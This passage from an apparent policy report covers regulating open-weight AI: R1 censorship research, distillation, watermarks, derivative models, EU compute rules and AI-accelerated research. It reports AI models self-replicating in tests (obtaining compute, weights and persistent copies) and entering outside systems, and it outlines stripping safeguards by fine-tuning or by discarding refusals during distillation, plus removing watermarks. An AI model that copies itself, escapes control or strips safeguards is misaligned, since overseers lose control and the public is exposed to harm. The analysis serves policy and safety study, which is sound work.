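China holds DeepSeek responsible for what its public service generates, and R1 responds to many questions about Chinese politics with official slogans or a refusal. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) established that this behaviour comes from the model itself rather than from a filter in DeepSeek's app.

The researchers gathered questions on subjects that Chinese censors had suppressed, such as Taiwan and Tiananmen Square. They dropped those that at least one of three American models treated as harmful, because any careful model might decline them. They put the rest to R1 and kept about 10,030 in English that it would not answer properly. R1 normally writes out some reasoning before it replies, but it skipped this step on these questions. In 97.3 per cent of cases it gave a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government, and in the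 others it refused outright. It did the same when people ran it privately. Because the researchers kept only questions that produced this result, their total does not show how often an ordinary user would encounter it. American government testers got a rough idea for a later DeepSeek model, V3.1. On one set of questions, it repeated misleading official narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3 per cent for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

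On 18 February 2025, less than three weeks after the Italian order, the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 without these restrictions. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity's staff identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model further with 40,000 prompts in several languages. Perplexity then tested it on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, using human reviewers and other language models to judge whether it was evading them. Perplexity's *R1 1776* page reports that the new model did as well as the original in the company's own tests of mathematics and reasoning. The page also lists eleven further fine-tuned models and twelve compressed ones made from R1 1776, so the change has passed to models built from it.

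The weights DeepSeek published for R1 still reflected China's content rules. A school in Kenya that downloaded the model to help with history lessons would have received the official Chinese view of Taiwan, perhaps without realising it. But China could not keep the model that way. Chinese officials could order DeepSeek to change its own service, but they had no similar power over Perplexity and could not recall the version of R1 it had altered. Other people could likewise train away the effects of a European or American rule that a developer had implemented through training, even a rule meant to prevent serious harm. Governments that want a model to give different answers in different countries will have more success regulating the businesses that offer it locally than asking its developer to satisfy every government at once.

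The episode also shows the main advantage that open weights offer a regulator. Naseh and colleagues could separate the model from the app because they had the model, whereas someone testing a closed system often cannot tell whether a refusal comes from training or from a filter. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, sets out supporters' wider argument that outsiders can audit open models, repeat one another's experiments and adapt the models at low cost, which lets more countries take part. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44 per cent of the year's papers that relied on a single family of language models used an open-weight one.

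Governments have also used this access. NIST, the American standards agency, lists tests of three Chinese open-weight models in 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Its testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model when it was released. A closed model from an uncooperative foreign company would have been much harder to examine as thoroughly. Many middle powers, which have no legal right to test a leading developer's closed models, could test open ones if they had the staff and hardware.

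Of the five steps of enforcement, publishing weights makes the third, observing the product, easier and the fourth, ordering a change, harder. This trade-off is bad if testers discover a grave danger after release, because their finding can prompt warnings and better defences but regulators cannot recall the model. The trade-off may be worthwhile for a less serious fault, since researchers will probably find it sooner and anyone can publish a correction. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* accepts that independent testing is valuable but points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba have released capable open-weight models without presenting safety evaluations comparable to a rival's.

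### Chinese models in American businesses

These problems would matter less if few people used open-weight models. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen family had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, while Hugging Face counted 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open language models from the United States, China and Europe, found 2.04 billion downloads in total by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. These figures evidently use different measures, and none shows the number of users. A company's servers may download a model hundreds of times, or download it once and use it to serve thousands of customers.

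A better sign of actual use comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes people's requests to models run by many companies. The ATOM Report found that Chinese models' share of the text processed by open models on OpenRouter rose from 2.8 per cent to over 70 per cent in fourteen months. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, but they use hosted models, and governments can regulate that use through the host.

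In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, the Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China, published a report on American firms that use Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that the Chinese models were already widely used because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones, but that much of this use was "hard to track". A company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy, and nobody along the way has to disclose where the model came from.

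A company can use an openly released model with little contact with its developer. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, where one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. An American regulator who wanted Alibaba to correct a fault in Qwen would therefore have no contract to use as leverage. But the regulator could easily reach Airbnb, which has offices, customers and a reputation to lose, and could require it to disclose which models it uses, test them and replace them if necessary. These powers seem more useful than any attempt to control downloads.

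The chairs compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They consider models harder to remove, because officials can find a radio on a tower more easily than a renamed model inside someone else's software, and replacing a model can take months. The comparison is weaker on dependence on the supplier. The chairs warn that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms. Such measures could deny American companies the next model but could not disable the one Airbnb already has, for the same reason that Washington cannot recall it. Supporters of open release can fairly count this as a benefit, especially for countries that saw how quickly the June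 order cut off Fable 5.

### Users whom regulators cannot find

A regulator has far fewer ways to intervene when the user is a criminal or an armed group. They do not apply for licences or publish the models they use, and if they run a model themselves, there is no account to close and no company to notice suspicious requests. The House chairs cite a recent case in South Korea, where someone broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used an openly available Chinese tool for probing computer defences, powered by a DeepSeek model. This does not establish how much the model contributed, since skilled attackers break into banks without AI. But if the attacker ran the model on private machines, DeepSeek could not have blocked their access even if it had known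 about the attack.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has begun to treat this as a problem of international security. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which UNIDIR published in November, examines the growing risk of open-source AI spreading to malicious non-state actors and why policy has not kept up. UNIDIR started a project on the subject in 2025. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (UNIDIR, 2025) describes the plan, in which researchers would first map how such actors could obtain AI capabilities and then assess whether existing arms control and non-proliferation agreements could help stop them.

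Agreements that control nuclear material will be difficult to adapt to published weights. They work partly because the material is scarce and hard to make, and because inspectors can measure how much a country holds. Police can also take the material away from a smuggler, but if they seize a computer with a model on it, the owner may have other copies or download it again. Delay is still useful even when open models are only a little behind closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British estimate that the gap in cyber abilities is four to seven months. Once a capable model is public, governments can still prosecute people who misuse it, and they can use it to look for weaknesses in their own banks before an attacker does.

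## When models produce content, training data and new models

A published model is hard to recall, but the file itself stays the same. People often use generative models to make something new, such as a picture, a set of training examples or another model. A rule written for the original model may not cover what is made with it, and the person who made it may be unknown to the regulator.

### Labels on AI-generated content

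One of the two main ways providers mark content is with a provenance record, a note attached to a file that states, for example, which system made it and when. The software that creates the file calculates a hash of its contents and signs the note and the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check whether someone has altered the note or the contents. The record is precise and takes little computation to read, but it is separate from the image data, so a screenshot doesn't include it.

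A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, too faint for people to notice. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's system for images, in which an encoder adds the pattern by slightly changing the picture after the model has made it. A matching decoder then checks for the pattern.

Text watermarks work by influencing the choice of words. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one. In a common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half at each step and slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice this, but someone with the key can count the tokens from each half. In 200 tokens of ordinary writing, about 100 will come from the favoured half, and fewer than one such text in 10,000 will have 130 or more by chance. In 20 tokens, the same proportion, 13 or more, occurs by chance about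 one time in eight. A short text therefore cannot carry a reliable watermark, and paraphrasing weakens the watermark in a longer text because it replaces the tokens.

The EU now requires providers of generative systems to mark their output as artificial in a form machines can detect. The duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to White & Case. Fines can be as high as those for developers of general-purpose models (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply, and the Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. Signatories must put both a signed record and a watermark on images, audio and video, because neither is reliable enough alone. They need only watermark free-form text, which cannot carry a record, and they don't have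 to mark very short text. They must also give the public a way to check content, but may limit the text detector to experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because it makes more mistakes.

These methods depend on the provider running the software. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can select tokens or save images with a program that has no watermarking step. For this reason, *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) describes the watermarks used on closed models as inapplicable to open ones. Signed records have a further problem because a private key sent to every user is no longer private. The Code's rules on protecting keys include an exception for systems that run locally and cannot keep a key safe.

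European law also imposes no marking duty on a company that publishes only a model. Guidelines that the European Commission (2026) adopted in July apply the duty to AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, even if they are open-source. A business that builds a service on a model must therefore mark what the service produces. An early draft of the Code suggested that developers of open-weight models should build marks into the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, but the final version only encourages watermarking at the level of the model. A private person who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons does not have to label it, even when posting it on social media. The Code's signatories must forbid users to remove provenance records, although they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee compliance. For open-source releases, they can meet this requirement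 with a note in the documentation.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, put more of the burden on the platforms where content appears. Providers must add a hidden label to the file's metadata and, for much synthetic content, a label that people can see or hear. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find. If a file has no label but shows signs of AI generation, the platform can mark it as suspected. Users who post synthetic content must declare it. Under its own labelling rules, the EU only encourages platforms to preserve marks, though other European laws may require more. The Chinese approach has a better chance of catching pictures from a privately run model, since most people who want an audience need a platform. But it depends on detection, which will sometimes mistake genuine photographs for synthetic ones.

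Researchers have tried to solve the problem of local use by training the model itself to favour the marked tokens. The watermark then appears whatever software the user chooses, at least until someone alters the weights. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the existing methods in 2025 and found that they did not survive common modifications. *OpenStamp* (2026) compared a new method with three others on Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, during further training on web text. Every 500 steps, the researchers measured how much watermarked text a detector caught when set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked text. All four watermarks weakened over 2,500 steps, though the new one held up best. Those steps covered about 60 million tokens, compared with trillions in pre-training.

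A user may also destroy a watermark unintentionally by merging the model with another, according to *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026), which proposes a way of training the watermark to survive. Closed services have weaknesses too. *MarkNull* (2026) reports that advanced removal techniques defeated Google's deployed watermark in a test on 20 images.

A watermark is fairly good evidence that a particular system made something, but its absence is poor evidence that a person did. With labelling rules, the public can learn a good deal about the output of large services. The rules are much less useful against someone determined to deceive, and could even help that person if people came to assume that anything unlabelled was real.

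### Training on another model's answers

An answer that a customer reads can also teach another model. A developer who wants to distil a model goes through roughly these steps:

1. Choose an ability to copy, such as programming, and collect thousands of prompts that call for it.
2. Send the prompts to the teacher and save its answers, along with its written reasoning if the service shows it.
3. Discard the bad answers. For programming, the developer can run the code to see whether it works.
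4. Fine-tune the student to reproduce the remaining answers, token by token.
5. Test the student, find out where it is weak, and go back to the teacher for more examples.

A developer who has the teacher model's weights can train the student model more effectively by using the probability the teacher assigned to every possible token, not just the token it produced.

This process doesn't copy the teacher's weights or the filters around it. If the developer discards the teacher's refusals at the third step, the student may not learn those either. A closed model with strong safeguards can therefore help someone make an open-weight model with weak ones.

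Distillation became a dispute between governments in 2026. In September, several US agencies issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique. The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

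Two months later, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that Chinese organisations were using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic rivals, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This is good evidence that the practice is common, but it cannot show how much of any one model's ability came from an American model, or whether the developer broke a law to get it.

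The American response has been milder than the accusation. Many people expected the government to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. By mid-October it had not done so, and the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Companies have done much of the defending themselves. In October, Anthropic reported large volumes of requests designed to extract its Claude models' reasoning and abilities. It stopped users from editing conversation history, which had been one way to extract the reasoning, and strengthened the separation between its models.

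These defences make distillation harder but probably can't stop it, because distillers want good answers, just as other customers do. A company can look for thousands of accounts that ask similar questions, but it will miss some and annoy honest customers who look suspicious.

Distilling a rival's model also does not remove the need for chips. The Chinese developer Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

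Many American companies disagree with the harsher critics of distillation in the US government. In July, more than 200 companies and organisations, including Google, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter describes distillation as a widely used way of improving and checking models, in a long tradition of learning from existing technology. It accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but calls for targeted legal and commercial remedies rather than sweeping restrictions on the technique.

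The letter is right about the technique, because a ban on distillation would stop a company from training a small, cheap model on the answers of its own large one, as many do. The Chinese ministry makes a similar point but does not address the complaint that some developers obtained a model's answers by evading the provider's terms and limits. An international rule would do better to target that conduct, such as the use of false accounts, than to try to define a forbidden kind of training. Even so, the rule would protect the original model's owner more than the public, because a model distilled with full permission can be just as dangerous as one distilled without it.

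Distillation also causes problems for safety rules based on training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) specify which compute a developer must count toward the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk.

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including examples later discarded | Yes |
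| Training the models that went into a merge | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No |
| Failed experiments that taught the developers something | No |

The teacher's training usually contributes far more than anything else to the student's capability. Producing a token takes about two operations for each weight in the model, so a teacher with 500 billion weights would need about 10^22 FLOP to write 10 billion tokens of examples. The student's developer must count those operations, but they come to only a thousandth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The developer does not have to count the teacher's own training, which is understandable, since developers often can't know how much compute someone else's model took to train. A student could therefore inherit a good deal of capability from a teacher trained with well over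 10^25 FLOP and still be counted as well below the threshold. The Commission can still place a capable student in the higher tier by a separate decision, but only if someone notices the model.

### Licences and documentation in model families

Most new models on public sites come from fine-tuning, merging or compressing old ones. The simplest merge averages the models' weights, so a weight of 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4 in an equal merge. The models need matching structures, and they usually share an ancestor. Compression rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, such as the 16 that four bits can represent. People fine-tune or merge models to change their behaviour, but they compress a model to make it cheaper to run and generally hope that its behaviour won't change.

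A model built from another may have a different licence from its parent. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models on Hugging Face in 320,065 cases and found that they differed in 15 per cent, or about 48,000. They also found that 84 per cent of the changes followed a single order of the 20 most common licences, running broadly from commercial and restrictive to permissive. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models forbids sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain neither condition.

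A changed licence label does not prove a breach, because the data records what uploaders declared and some may have had permission. But a user who finds a model under an MIT licence has no reason to suspect that the original came with restrictions. Laufer and colleagues think the pull towards openness is stronger than developers' fear of being sued.

Nearly every model whose lineage is recorded has a description, but a derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent model's. About 30 per cent of derivatives have descriptions containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that the uploader's software filled in the page. Derivatives also list fewer languages than their parent models, and increasingly list only English. A regulator reading the page of a third-generation model may learn little about what it can do or how it was tested.

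A model's recorded lineage may also be wrong. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that this can happen without dishonesty, because uploaders leave out the parent model or enter the wrong one, and other people re-upload models. These errors matter for security because related models tend to share weaknesses. Prompts that attackers have refined against a base model work better on its descendants than prompts refined against an unrelated model. One method of finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, uses the base model's weights and works less well without them.

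The paper tries to identify a model's true parents by examining the models themselves. Training a model on a text raises the probability it assigns to that text, and the researchers expect the model's descendants to keep some of that increase. Such methods could help an auditor check whether a supplier built on the model it named. Even the signatories of Microsoft's letter, who support open release, concede that modified versions are hard to trace.

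Distillation doesn't appear in these trees because *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts a model as derived only if it starts from another model's weights. DeepSeek, for instance, made some smaller models by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. By that definition they descend from Qwen and Llama, even though they learned to reason from R1's answers. A regulator who found a fault in R1's reasoning and used the trees to look for affected models would miss them.

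### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the modifier in principle becomes a provider if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a difference. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

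Suppose a developer trained the original model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for becoming a provider by modifying it is 10^24 FLOP. If a thousand people each modify the model using 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.5% of the threshold, together they use 5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the original training took. But the Commission would consider each person separately, so none of them would become a provider, even if one of them had removed every safeguard.

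That person may not have needed all of that compute. For a model with 100 billion weights, 5 × 10^21 FLOP is enough to train on about 8 billion tokens. Perplexity used 40,000 prompts to remove China's content rules from R1. Even if each prompt and answer together took 2,000 tokens, the total would be 80 million. If removing safeguards took a similar amount of data, it would use about one per cent of the modifier's compute and 0.005 per cent of the compute allowed under the threshold.

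Crossing the line would also change little in this example. The original model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so its developer has no duty to test it for systemic risk. Someone who used 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it would become a provider, but would only have to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data. The combined total, 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, would still be in the lower tier. The rule matters more when the original is in the higher tier, because a modifier who crosses the line must notify the Commission and carry out the full set of safety duties. But for a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the line is at 10^25, and few organisations could afford to cross it.

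The Commission has reasonable arguments for the rule. It wanted conditions that are simple to check, because many people have to work out whether they are providers, and it did not think it feasible to list every capability that matters. Compute is a single number, and the guidelines allow a 30 per cent margin of error in estimating it. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed amount would treat large and small models differently. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy and that few modifications may currently meet the test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the small number as an advantage, because most people can adapt models without taking on a provider's paperwork.

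The rules are less clear about small modifications with large effects. The AI Office could argue that the one-third figure is only an indication, and that removing the safeguards from a systemic-risk model plainly changes its risk significantly. A modifier could reply that the FAQ specifically limits the duties to modifications above one third. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide.

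The labelling rules treat the same modifier differently. Under the Commission's 2026 guidelines, a company that retrains someone else's generative system and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system, however little compute the retraining used. If one of the thousand modifiers did this with a chatbot, it would have to mark the chatbot's output as artificial but would have no duty to find out whether the chatbot now helps people build weapons.

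### Testing for changes in behaviour

A regulator could instead base the rule on what the modified model does. It would run the same tests on the original and modified models, and give the modifier a provider's duties if the results differed by more than a set margin. The tests might measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, how well it performs dangerous tasks and whether its watermark still works.

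In the example, this would probably cover the one modifier who removed the safeguards but not those who taught the model Swahili or tax law. It would also apply to merges, which can greatly change a model without new training, and to distilled student models, if the regulator knew what to compare them with. Someone who used more than 10^24 FLOP on harmless improvements might have fewer duties than under the present rule.

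Computing time would be a small part of the cost of testing. Running 1,000 prompts with answers of 1,000 tokens each through a model with 100 billion weights takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, or one part in 25,000 of what each modifier used. Refusals are also fairly easy to score automatically. Dangerous abilities are much more expensive to measure, because specialists have to design the tasks, try hard to draw out the model's full abilities and judge the results. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Fable 5 alone. With around 200 new derivatives of Qwen appearing every day, and perhaps more as AI agents take over routine fine-tuning, nobody could examine them all this way. A workable system would screen every model cheaply and reserve specialist testing for those that failed the screening or became popular.

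Such a rule would also be less predictable for honest developers, who would not know their duties until they had trained the model. Fine-tuning on harmless material can accidentally weaken refusals, so a hospital that adapted a model to its own records might become a provider. If the regulator published the tests, people could train models to pass them, and if it kept them secret, modifiers could not check their own work. The tests would also miss any backdoor whose trigger they did not include.

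If a regulator tests each model only against its parent, a family of models could lose its safeguards over five generations without any single step exceeding the allowed margin. To prevent this, the regulator would need to compare each model with its earliest known ancestor, perhaps using a lineage registry, or set a minimum standard that every model must meet. A minimum standard would also catch models whose original developer never added safeguards.

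Regulators could still use compute as an early warning of large projects, which they may want to know about before training ends. For small modifications, which are far more numerous, testing at the hosting site seems more promising, since the site has the file and can delay listing it even if the uploader is unknown.

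## When AI systems help to develop and copy AI

Testing derivative models at the hosting site will be harder if AI agents make many of them with little human effort. Agents already do much of the routine work of building models, and people often confuse three claims about them: that AI speeds up research directed by people, that AI can conduct research with little human direction, and that AI systems can copy themselves or keep themselves running without permission. A company could use AI to double its pace of research while people still made every important decision, and a model that is mediocre at research might still copy itself to a rented server. The claims therefore need separate evidence and different laws.

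### How much AI speeds up human researchers

The most detailed public measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

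On AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many tests into one score, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

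METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for AI's share and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A regulator who monitored only compute would therefore have missed the acceleration.

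In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She attributes progress to two sources, the amount of compute a developer uses for training and how efficiently the developer uses it. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double to four units while compute still contributes one, efficiency must contribute three, so it has to improve three times as fast. If efficiency had contributed two-thirds of the original progress, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

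Finding these improvements takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally, so output rises with the square root of labour if the supply of computers stays the same. Tripling output then takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she arrives at a range of four to nine times as much labour, then raises her estimate to about ten times because researchers make the easiest discoveries first.

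She notes that ten is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported informally. This is weak support for the estimate, because EconoTimes gives twelve as the top of the range in polls on the company's chat service, and METR gave those polls little weight because staff had not thought much about their answers. The estimate also depends on how much labour is assumed to contribute to research output. If labour counted for a third instead of half, tripling the output would take 27 times the labour. That is more than twice the highest answer in the polls, and would be a reason to doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration.

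### Research with little human direction

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Other researchers have tested how much of the scientific judgement can come from models.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models design experiments and learn from the results. The researchers wrote eight open-ended problems resembling the work of a leading AI laboratory. The model being tested chose the experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them and reported the results. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, an advanced Nvidia chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human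 attempt.

Of the twenty models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. It matched the experts with 2.3 times less computing, so an experiment programme that took the best expert 40 chip-hours would take the model about 17. With only eight problems, the confidence interval for the 2.3 runs from 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The models' final scores, which measure the quality of their results, did not speed up in the same way and continued to double about every 14.6 months.

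Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a problem to solve. Models seem to be worse at choosing a problem worth solving, which is another part of research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and checked how often a model preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers. They estimated that humans agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, or on about 55 pairs, compared with about 46 expected from guessing.

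In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent whole research projects to carry out. They took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and web access to produce a paper on each question. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers.

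The agent did all the engineering without help, but both reviewers rejected its papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. It sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and they found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but it mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent. When the researchers repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all the same failings.

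Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the question their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. The models are also out of date, since Opus 5.5 came out later. Even so, the result fits with the others. Agents do well when somebody has defined the problem and the measure of success, and less well when they must decide what would count as an answer or when to start again. Measured by how many steps a human still has to decide, AI research has become much more automated but is not yet autonomous.

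### Copying without permission

An AI needs different skills to copy itself than to do good research. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering four things a model must do to spread by itself: obtain money and computing power, get hold of its own weights, set up a copy on another machine, and keep the copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine groups when only the hardest versions were counted. The models often failed to pass identity checks or to set up copies that would last, and the institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

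Models have improved since. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put success rates on its replication tests at about 5 per cent in 2023 and 60 per cent in 2025. The institute had not seen a model try to replicate spontaneously, and thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests measure whether a model can replicate when told to, not whether it would do so uninstructed. The tests also predate the present generation of models. In 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests.

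Publishing weights makes one of the four tasks unnecessary, because a model does not need to steal weights that are already on a public site. It would still need somewhere to run, and a large model would need rented servers. The companies that rent out servers can ask for identification and payment, so they are better placed than the developer to stop such a model from spreading.

### What rule-makers can find out

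Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Evidence about such acceleration changed so quickly in 2026 that a legislature would have struggled to use it.

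In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the evidence was inadequate. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, because other evidence had since shown that the model was not capable enough.

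In its next public report, in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company called it plausible in a private version that the speed-up had exceeded that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

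Nine months passed between the February report and that filing. The EU took about two years between adopting its AI Act and enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, AI will change as much during another two-year delay as it would have in four years at the former rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that these abilities are also getting harder to measure, so legislators cannot simply order better tests.

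Much of the best evidence is also private. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, in order to remove what the company called "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason is serious, because rivals with weaker precautions could use a published research method as freely as published weights. But the public then has to trust METR's judgement, and METR depends on companies for access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and improving capabilities.

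Outsiders cannot make up for this by testing released models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the usual rate, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. Voluntary disclosures also leave gaps. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers weeks of work, but Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model's abilities and safety.

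Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic's evidence. A subpoena would work for an American company, but other governments would still depend on what the US government chose to share. The EU's AI Act gives them little help because it mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and a developer can use a model for its own research for months without selling it. An international body could help if its staff had a right to read the unredacted evidence and a duty to keep the technical details secret.

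### Responsibility for an agent's acts

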